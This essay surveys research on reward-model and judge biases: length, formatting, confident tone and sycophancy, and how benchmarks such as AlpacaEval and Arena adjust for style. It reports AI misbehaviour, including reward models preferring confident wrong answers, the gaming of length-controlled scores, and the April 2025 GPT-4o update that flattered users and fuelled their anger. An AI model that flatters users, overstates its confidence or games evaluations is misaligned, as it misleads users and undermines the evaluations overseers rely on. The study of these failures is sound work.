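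Even a pure preference for informative answers would not always favour the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models judging answers about images have an "informativeness bias", meaning they tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original test data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68 percent on the original pairs and 50 percent on the balanced ones. Much of the judges' apparent skill may therefore have come from favouring informative answers, which happened to be better in most of the original pairs.

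The work of Hu and colleagues supports the modest conclusion that people and models often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so it would be wrong to treat the whole preference as an error. But information is itself a cue with several roles. It may be what the reader asked for, suggest that the writer knows the subject, or make a wrong answer more convincing.

Formatting is easier to isolate because the same words can appear with or without it. Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with versions that had headings, lists and bold type. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias and does not reflect a real gain in readability. The gap suggests that these judges give formatting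 more weight than the two annotators did. But with only 60 human judgements, 57 percent could reflect no preference or a clear one, and neither annotator had to use the answers for anything.

### Confident tone

A confident tone is harder to classify than length or formatting, because its value depends on whether the answer is right. If a source sounds sure when it is probably correct and hesitant when it is not, readers can use its tone to judge how far to trust each answer. Suppose a model gives half its answers confidently and half with hedges, and that 80 percent of the confident answers and 50 percent of the hedged ones are correct. If training then rewards confidence until every answer sounds sure, the model is still correct 65 percent of the time, but readers can no longer tell from its tone which answers are more reliable. Padding, by contrast, wastes a reader's time but usually leaves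 the useful content in place.

Tone is already a weak guide to confidence and accuracy in many models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and compared these ratings with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. The average correlation across questions was only 0.135. Because the probabilities are an imperfect guide to accuracy, they also compared stated confidence with the share of answers that were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.29 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.19 for their base models.

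*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also found that the same expression of certainty or doubt can go with very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions, often depending on their difficulty. "Almost certainly" may therefore be good evidence on easy questions but poor evidence on hard ones, where readers need it most. Raters are unlikely to correct for this, because people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite.

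Reward models often favour confidence regardless of accuracy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared identical copies of answers, one with a random high confidence score and the other with a random low one. Because the scores were random, they were not evidence of quality, but the reward models tested consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Fein and colleagues found a similar result with ordinary language. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers, and all five of their reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

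The damage this does in training is less clear. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model generally made language models more accurate but made their stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In more recent runs by Lamparth and colleagues, training a small Llama model with a newer reward model weakened the link between confidence and accuracy only when they added a penalty for long answers. Average stated confidence then rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72 to 65 percent. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedges, which take up words, and that reward models treat the absence of hedges as confidence. A reward model's preference for confidence can therefore have no visible effect on training until another pressure, such as a length penalty,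 is added.

Ignoring tone would be a poor remedy, because a well-placed hedge is useful. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to judge the answers should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Confidence should therefore raise the score of a correct answer and lower that of a wrong one, so no single weight on tone, including zero, can produce this ranking.

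The ranking alone is not enough to make a model state its confidence honestly, because the size of the rewards also matters. Suppose a model earns q points for stating confidence q when it is right and loses q points when it is wrong. If it has a 60 percent chance of being right, its expected gain is 0.2q, so it does best to claim complete certainty. One method that Leng and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. It adds a bonus proportional to stated confidence when an answer scores above the recent average and subtracts one when it scores below, so the best policy in theory is to state either full confidence or none. The method nevertheless reduced overconfidence in their experiments.

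A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because it gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a stated confidence of q by (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and by q² if it is wrong. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6, and 0.33 if it states 0.9. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines such a rule with a reward for correct answers. It proves that the best policy under the combined reward is accurate and well calibrated, and in its experiments calibration improved substantially with little loss of accuracy.

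*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit poorly designed combined rewards and end up less accurate than if they had been trained for accuracy alone, especially on harder questions. Even among the better designs, some tend to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence.

All of these rewards require knowing whether an answer was right. If an answer can be checked, developers can reward the model for confidence only when it is justified. For advice on sleep or a difficult conversation, they usually have only raters' opinions, which a confident tone may already have influenced.

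## People's own choices as the standard

The simplest reference standard is what people choose. Researchers give people and the reward model the same counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the cue, and call the cue a shortcut if the model favours it more than people do. If people favour it just as much, the model has learned their preference correctly, whether or not they had good reasons for it.

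A reward model trained on preference data can still fail this test, because it may have learned to reward lists when people actually preferred something else that appeared with them. Making the pairs needed to check this is harder than it sounds.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Skipping the pairs and comparing the average scores of answers with and without a cue can show a large effect even for a cue that the reward model ignores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos, the effect of the typos will look like an effect of negativity.

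A better idea is to ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only the cue. But language models tend to correct other flaws too. Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a cue that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these altered reviews scored −7.6 on a public reward model. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing those two versions would wrongly conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

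Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so the difference between them is zero, which is the right answer. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this to a whole collection and averages the results:

- for an answer that has the cue: r(cue removed, then restored) − r(cue removed)
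- for an answer that lacks the cue: r(cue added) − r(cue added, then removed)

Every text in these comparisons has been through the rewriter at least once, so habits that the rewriter applies to everything should cancel out.

The two averages can differ, and Reber and colleagues advise researchers to consider which one they need. Suppose writers use lists for recipes and prose for condolences. Taking the list out of a recipe makes it worse, so lists have a positive effect in the first average. Putting a letter of condolence into bullet points also makes it worse, so lists have a negative effect in the second. A single figure for "the effect of lists" would blend the two in proportion to how many recipes and condolences are in the collection.

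Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on which way it is changing the cue, and if those changes add to the score without interacting with the cue. In the vowel experiment, where the true effect should be about zero, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while both simpler methods drifted away.

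The choice of method matters for real reward models too. On several leading ones, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. They also examined a model trained to correct another model's biases, including length, and found that it improved less on length than the simple comparison implied.

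RATE measures only how a reward model responds to a cue. To call that response a bias, researchers still need to know how people respond to the same pairs.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of one of these features, then rewrote that version with less of it. The two rewrites formed the pair.

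They report two measures over N pairs. Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(more of the cue) > r(less)]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[r(more of the cue) > r(less)] − 1[most raters chose more of the cue] |

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the cue, and human skew is the same share calculated from the raters' majority choices. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. A good model needs both a skew close to the human one and low miscalibration, because the skews can match even when the model and the raters often disagree. For example, if the model and the raters' majority each choose the list in 60 of 100 pairs, miscalibration can range from zero, if they choose it in the same 60 pairs, to 80 percent, if they both choose it in only 20.

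Both measures count a score gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 5. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, but it makes the measures less informative about training, where the size of the gap matters.

### Five cues and a hundred pairs for each

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena to study structure, jargon and length. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language processing research, since a scientific question needs a specific answer.

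Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They could also call a tie. Most of the raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through the survey site Prolific. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves. They compared the human choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection and three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

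The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, but people chose it about as often, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five cues, at roughly 15 percent. Without the human comparison, it would look like the worst bias in the study. Miscalibration was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5 percent of pairs, which looks like indifference, while people chose it in only 20.9 percent. The models chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7 percent. Across all five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time.

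A model that chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5 percent of the time, independently of people's choices, would disagree with them on about 49 percent of pairs. The reward models did no better than that, so they apparently could not predict which uses of jargon people would like. For structure, two judges who independently chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time would disagree on about 19 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the observed 15 percent. Most of the agreement on structure therefore comes from people and the models both usually preferring it, and the result is weak evidence about whether the models can identify when a list is the wrong choice.

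The language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each cue correlated with the choices on these pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, then, the model favoured answers with more of a cue, while people slightly favoured answers with less. The researchers describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because they show that the models' preferences were not simply a stronger version of people's. However, the averages cover very different cues, and people clearly favoured structure.

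### Correcting a list of biases drawn up in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases out. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label, so the answer with the cue always lost. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per cue reduced the reward models' average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and the average gap between model and human skew from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

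The averages conceal large differences between the cues. All figures in this table are percentage points.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95 percent interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

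Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average improvement. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, since the reward models had already matched people on structure and had favored sycophancy less than people did. The intervals for both rises include zero, so the rises could be noise. These intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, but both sets of results came from the same pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison could give a firmer answer. Still, the new examples were designed to reduce skew, and for these two cues that reduction moved the models away from people's choices.

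This happened because the biases were listed before they were checked against people's choices. The human judgements gave no reason to correct for structure, but the training examples still taught the models to mark it down. Sycophancy is a harder case for this standard. If people's own choices are the standard, the reward models were giving agreement too little credit, and the correction should have increased that credit. Hardly anyone would want that, but objecting to it requires another standard, such as expert judgement of what the agreeable answers said.

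More recent work often proceeds in the same order. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a predefined set of attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and edits the final layer of a reward model to make it less sensitive to them. For each new dataset, the method chooses which attributes to suppress by how strongly they affect the model's scores, without looking at which answers people preferred. It does limit how much accuracy the model may lose on earlier preference data. But a real and widely shared preference, such as the one for structure in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues, would also have a strong effect on scores.

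### Adjusting for style by regression

Rewriting answers and recruiting raters is expensive when a leaderboard compares dozens of models, so evaluators often use a statistical adjustment instead. The best-known example is an adjustment to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. The main score is the model's win rate.

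AlpacaEval's designers chose not to correct for length, because people showed a similar preference for long answers in the data the designers examined. By the standard of people's own choices, that was a sound decision. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could raise their scores by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise, standard and detailed answers. Its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 percent when it was asked to be concise to 64.3 percent when it was asked for detail. They argue that systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that people's preference would probably not have allowed. A judge can therefore match people's choices on one set of answers and stop matching them once developers tune their models to score well with that judge.

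Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction)

The model term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is a weight estimated for each model. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

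The adjusted win rate is calculated by setting the length term to zero and keeping the other terms unchanged. Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which gives a predicted win rate of 65 percent, compared with 50 percent without the length term. The adjusted figure estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

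After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the three styles. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and several open models with long answers fell eight places. The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this increase was not due to chance was moderate (p = 0.07).

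Chatbot Arena's ranking at the time still reflected any preference its voters had for longer responses. If removing the judge's preference for length brings its ranking closer to Arena's, the judge was probably giving length more weight than the voters did. The voters may still have given length some weight, and reducing the judge's preference to their level might have brought the rankings closer than removing it did.

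The length adjustment requires each model's answers to vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this, so the adjusted win rate can be wrong for a model whose answers are nearly always long. For such a model, the regression extrapolates to shorter answers that the model never wrote.

Length control can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to brevity, so the win rate rose from 3.7 percent without length control to 25.9 percent with it. A penalty on large length weights lowered it to 12.2 percent.

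### How Arena controls for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to its users' votes. In 2024 its researchers added style to the formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, use

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The style-controlled ranking orders the models by β alone.

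Length had by far the largest weight. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later tried also controlling for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, which lowered Grok 3 and raised Claude 3.7.

Arena now adjusts its rankings for style. Its *FAQ* explains that votes are fed into a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control on a rival leaderboard. Arena does not apply style control by default everywhere, though. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search. It made the formula without style control the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the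 difference.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for a new batch of votes, collected by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena adjusts for both effects with the same mathematics it uses for length, but the case for removing the effect of position is much stronger, because many people have reasons to want a longer answer and nobody has a reason to want the one on the left. The case for removing the effect of company falls between these two in strength, since a voter may want the conversation to continue in the same manner.

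### Does the adjustment leave substance?

Li and colleagues present the adjusted ranking as a first step towards separating substance from style. But if a model writes more where it has more to say, the regression will attribute to length wins that were due to content. They acknowledge this problem and give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Setting the length term to zero then removes some of the substance along with the style.

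The weight may also reflect preferences that people would endorse. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time. Arena's explanation is that users had probably asked for a harsh tone, with prompts such as "Roast me". A formula with one weight for each tone treats the harshness those users wanted the same as rudeness to someone who wanted help.

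LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style weights were fairly stable over time. This makes them less likely to reflect a passing fashion, but stability can't show whether they reflect a real preference or a consistent error.

AlpacaEval and Arena use similar formulas, but AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, while Arena's voters are people. Researchers can compare the model's preference for length with people's and call the excess a bias. If people's own choices are the standard, Arena voters cannot overrate length, because their votes define how much it should count. Removing the length term from their votes therefore applies some other standard, under which length should count for less or not at all.

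The adjusted ranking can still be useful without any claim about bias. A developer who plans to set the length of a model's answers wants to know which model is best at a given length, which the adjusted ranking is meant to show. The unadjusted ranking is better for someone who will use the models as they come, because the length and layout are part of what they will get.

Researchers could also use the same regression to compare a reward model with people, by fitting it once to people's votes and once to the reward model's choices on the same answers. A difference between the two weights for length would be a bias, and researchers would correct the reward model's weight toward the human weight instead of toward zero.

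### Where the standard breaks down

Counterfactual pairs rarely differ in only one cue. To illustrate a pair that differs in length, Bharadwaj and colleagues use a short sentence on the benefits of exercise and a longer version. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names two kinds of exercise, mentions cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". Raters may prefer it for the extra advice or reject it for the jargon.

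Their example of a vagueness pair has a similar problem. The specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. Since the reward models chose the more structured answer in nearly nine out of ten structure pairs, some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure. The structure pairs may also be flawed, because the appendix gives the same instruction for making an answer less structured as for removing flattery. This may be only an error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs did not test what they were meant to test.

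Rewriting twice cancels changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting typos, but it doesn't solve the problem here. A rewriter can't change an answer's length without adding or removing content, which violates the first assumption behind RATE.

The human side of the comparison is less solid than a single percentage suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how well the three raters agreed, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds, and leaving out ties and three-way splits. The lowest possible score is therefore 67 percent. Agreement was 86 percent for vagueness, 81 for structure, 77 for jargon, 74 for sycophancy and 72 for length. Working backwards, all three raters agreed on about 57 percent of the vagueness pairs and 42 percent of the structure pairs, but on only 22 percent of the sycophancy pairs and 16 percent of the length pairs. Three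 people tossing coins would agree 25 percent of the time. (Votes for a tie make the chance figure somewhat lower.)

For length and sycophancy, then, the majority choice on a given pair was close to arbitrary, so a reward model could hardly have matched it. Vagueness had the clearest majorities and the largest improvement after correction, but the people who rated those pairs had also chosen vagueness as a flaw to study.

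Low agreement could mean that raters had no real preference, or that they had strong but opposing ones. A majority vote doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a list on every question and 40 percent prefer prose. If one person judges each pair, the human skew is 60 percent. With panels of three it is 65 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the panels grow, even though people's preferences stay the same. With large enough panels, a reward model that always chose the list would have the right skew and no miscalibration, but 40 percent of its users would get the wrong format every time.

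Small panels also cause the opposite problem. With the same 60 to 40 split, a majority of a three-person panel will choose prose 35 percent of the time, so a model that always predicted the more popular choice would still have a miscalibration of 35 percent. Comparing the model's predicted probability with the share of raters who chose each version would avoid both problems, but it would require far more than three raters per pair.

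The most fundamental limit of this standard is that it cannot detect a bias the reward model shares with people, even with perfect pairs and thousands of raters. A reward model that learns the sum R + D exactly, value plus distortion, will agree with people on every pair and appear unbiased however large D is. People and models seem to share some weaknesses. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, and report that the ratings were too high for answers with factual errors. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer about a drug dose and the reward model does too, its measured miscalibration on that pair is zero.

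## Expert judgement and written criteria as the standard

Expert judgement is useful as a reference standard because experts can catch errors that ordinary raters and a reward model both miss. A pharmacist, for example, would probably notice a wrong drug dose. Researchers ask ordinary raters and qualified judges to assess the same answers, then look for cues that explain where the two groups differ. If ordinary raters score answers higher than the experts do mainly when the answers sound confident, the raters are biased towards a confident tone, and a reward model that learns this bias from them has learned a shortcut.

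With numerical ratings, this amounts to a regression over the answers:

ordinary rating − expert rating = a + c × cue + error

The constant a absorbs any general difference in strictness. The coefficient c is the weight ordinary raters give the cue minus the weight experts give it. Ordinary raters overrate the cue if c is positive and underrate it if c is negative. If c is zero, there is no bias by this standard, even if both groups like the cue very much.

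Unlike a test with counterfactual pairs, this method doesn't need answers with matching content, because experts can assess the content of each one. But the same features that sway ordinary readers can also sway experts. Suppose a confident tone raises ordinary ratings by 0.2 and expert ratings by 0.1 without improving the answers. Then c is 0.1, and the method misses half of the distortion. The judges Wu and Aji found too lenient on factual errors included experts.

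### Errors that a confident tone hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, made this comparison for tone. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions about style. Some asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, some for an authoritative, persuasive one, and others for simple words or for complex, technical language. The models are now several generations old, but the main findings are about the raters.

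Including answers written without such an instruction, there were 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowd workers marked errors, scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own verdicts as the "expert" ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that the crowd workers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

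| Style of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 |

In this collection, the assertive answers had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones, but the crowd treated an assertive tone as a sign of fewer errors and marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

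The crowd made the opposite mistake with complexity. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but the crowd's error ratings hardly reflected this difference. A reward model trained to ignore complexity would therefore lose some evidence about accuracy.

The evidence is stronger for the assertiveness finding than for the complexity finding. The 300 examples were spread over five styles, about 60 for each, so the complexity result rests on roughly 11 wrong answers against 15, a difference that could easily be chance. For assertiveness, the gap between crowd and researchers widened by 17 points from cautious to assertive answers, which by a rough calculation is a little over twice the standard error.

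The scores for overall quality are closer to the data that developers use to train reward models. Assertiveness correlated with these scores at 0.68 and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, they measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters therefore missed many errors in answers that sounded sure, and gave little weight to the errors they did notice.

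It is unclear what made the researchers experts. They had no special qualification in the subjects of the answers, and they were testing their own hypothesis. Their advantage was probably that they took more care than the crowd workers, who received 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. The median rate was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers and check them for seven types of error, looking up facts where necessary. Much of the gap may be due to a difference in effort, and better-paid crowd workers with more time might have closed part of it.

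### Agreement that lay raters overlook

Expert judgement is easier to defend as a standard for factual errors, because anyone can look up the answer afterwards. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied emotional support, where there is no answer to look up. They took 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 respond to each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

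They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing includes calming the user and calling their feelings understandable. Reframing includes offering another interpretation of events or gently questioning the user's moral view of them. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's explanation of what happened, agreeing with their judgement of other people, or intensifying the emotion. Two language models coded nearly 9,000 responses for these behaviours, and two clinically trained raters independently coded 60.

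Both roles made the responses more soothing. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less than the model did without instructions, while the therapist did the reverse. The difference in endorsement came mostly from agreement. The friend accepted the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, usually in a measured tone.

Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 American adults, who each read one post with its three responses, coded the same behaviours and rated how helpful each response was. About three people rated each response. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked, and they rarely reported an endorsement that wasn't there. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's responses 2.87 for helpfulness on average, the therapist's 2.78 and the uninstructed model's 2.73.

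A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little preference for or against endorsement. Unlike the crowd raters judging assertive answers, these raters did not clearly overrate the cue. They often missed it, and their ratings hardly changed with it. That is a bias only if endorsement should have changed the ratings, which the study doesn't establish. The trained raters recorded whether and how strongly a response endorsed the user's view, but did not judge whether this made the response better or worse. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly, and they did not measure how users fared afterwards.

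The trained raters agreed with each other less about endorsement than about soothing or reframing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. The 30 endorsements include only those on which both trained raters agreed, so the lay raters' 60 percent excludes the disputed cases. When Chi and colleagues compared the average lay rating of endorsement with the average expert rating, agreement was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts. But averaging raises agreement by removing some of the differences between individuals, so a single lay rater is still much less reliable than a single expert. Even so, the two experts agreed only moderately about endorsement, so their ratings can't support fine distinctions about how much of it a reward model should reward.

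### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose between users' ratings and expert opinion before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

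Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model at length before its release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, started to withdraw the update on 28 April, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

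The update was an improvement by the standard of users' choices in the trial. OpenAI later judged it by a different standard, since its published rules already discouraged sycophancy and it concluded that the testers had noticed something real. But user feedback after the release also contributed to the company's decision to withdraw the update, so users and experts were not simply opposed. OpenAI said in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer trial might have led users to the same verdict, though the lasting effects of flattering answers are a question about outcomes.

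The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" could not have corrected a reward model by itself, because it didn't identify a cue that anyone could have used to relabel training data. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good, but training a model to behave differently still requires someone to say what the fault is.

### What written criteria change

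Written criteria are meant to describe a fault in terms that other people can apply. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule against sycophancy. Under this rule, the substance of an answer to a factual question should not depend on the user's stated opinion, and the model should give constructive criticism when users ask for comments on their work.

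In one of the examples, a user shares a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern breaks the rule, although many users would enjoy it. OpenAI's approved reply is also full of praise, but it mentions the missing pattern and adds that this is fine in a modern haiku. So raters who apply the rule can still reward warmth, as long as it doesn't replace information.

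OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks answers by confidence and correctness, from confident and right down to confident and wrong. Fein and colleagues proposed the same ranking for reward models, but the Model Spec adds giving no answer in the middle. A rater who follows this ranking must decide whether an answer is right before giving any credit for confidence.

Criteria like these make it possible to call a preference a mistake without a theory of what people ought to want. Hosking and colleagues gave two groups different instructions. One group scored overall quality using whatever criteria they thought important, and imagined how happy they would be to receive each answer. Someone in this group who gave an assertive answer a high score because they liked its tone was following the instructions. The other group marked errors and had to judge whether each answer was factually correct, with the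 help of Wikipedia or Google. Someone in this group who passed a false claim because it sounded authoritative failed at the task, whatever their tastes, even though the tone may have affected both people in the same way.

Raters do not always apply written criteria. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than the others to contain false statements or contradict itself. Although the instructions told raters to judge each type of error separately, they marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the others. They had apparently formed a low opinion of the whole answer and let it affect their judgement on every criterion. A confident tone could similarly raise their opinion of the whole answer and lead them to mark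 fewer errors.

The list also affected overall scores, which followed errors more closely when raters had first checked for errors than when they had never seen the list. A developer may want this if accuracy is on the list and raters would otherwise neglect it. But qualities missing from the list, such as charm or ease of reading, probably lose influence over the score. A cue can then look like a bias only because the list omits the reason people value it.

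Criteria can also change how a reward model scores answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made a second version of the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They did this without retraining, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When they used each version to pick the best of several candidate answers, the second consistently picked less sycophantic ones. The original model could therefore detect many sycophantic answers but did not lower their scores enough until the prompt asked for truthfulness.

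### Who sets the criteria

If a cue is judged a bias because it violates a written rule, that judgement is only as good as the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more have commented, including staff in research, product, policy, legal and communications. Some changes came from public feedback.

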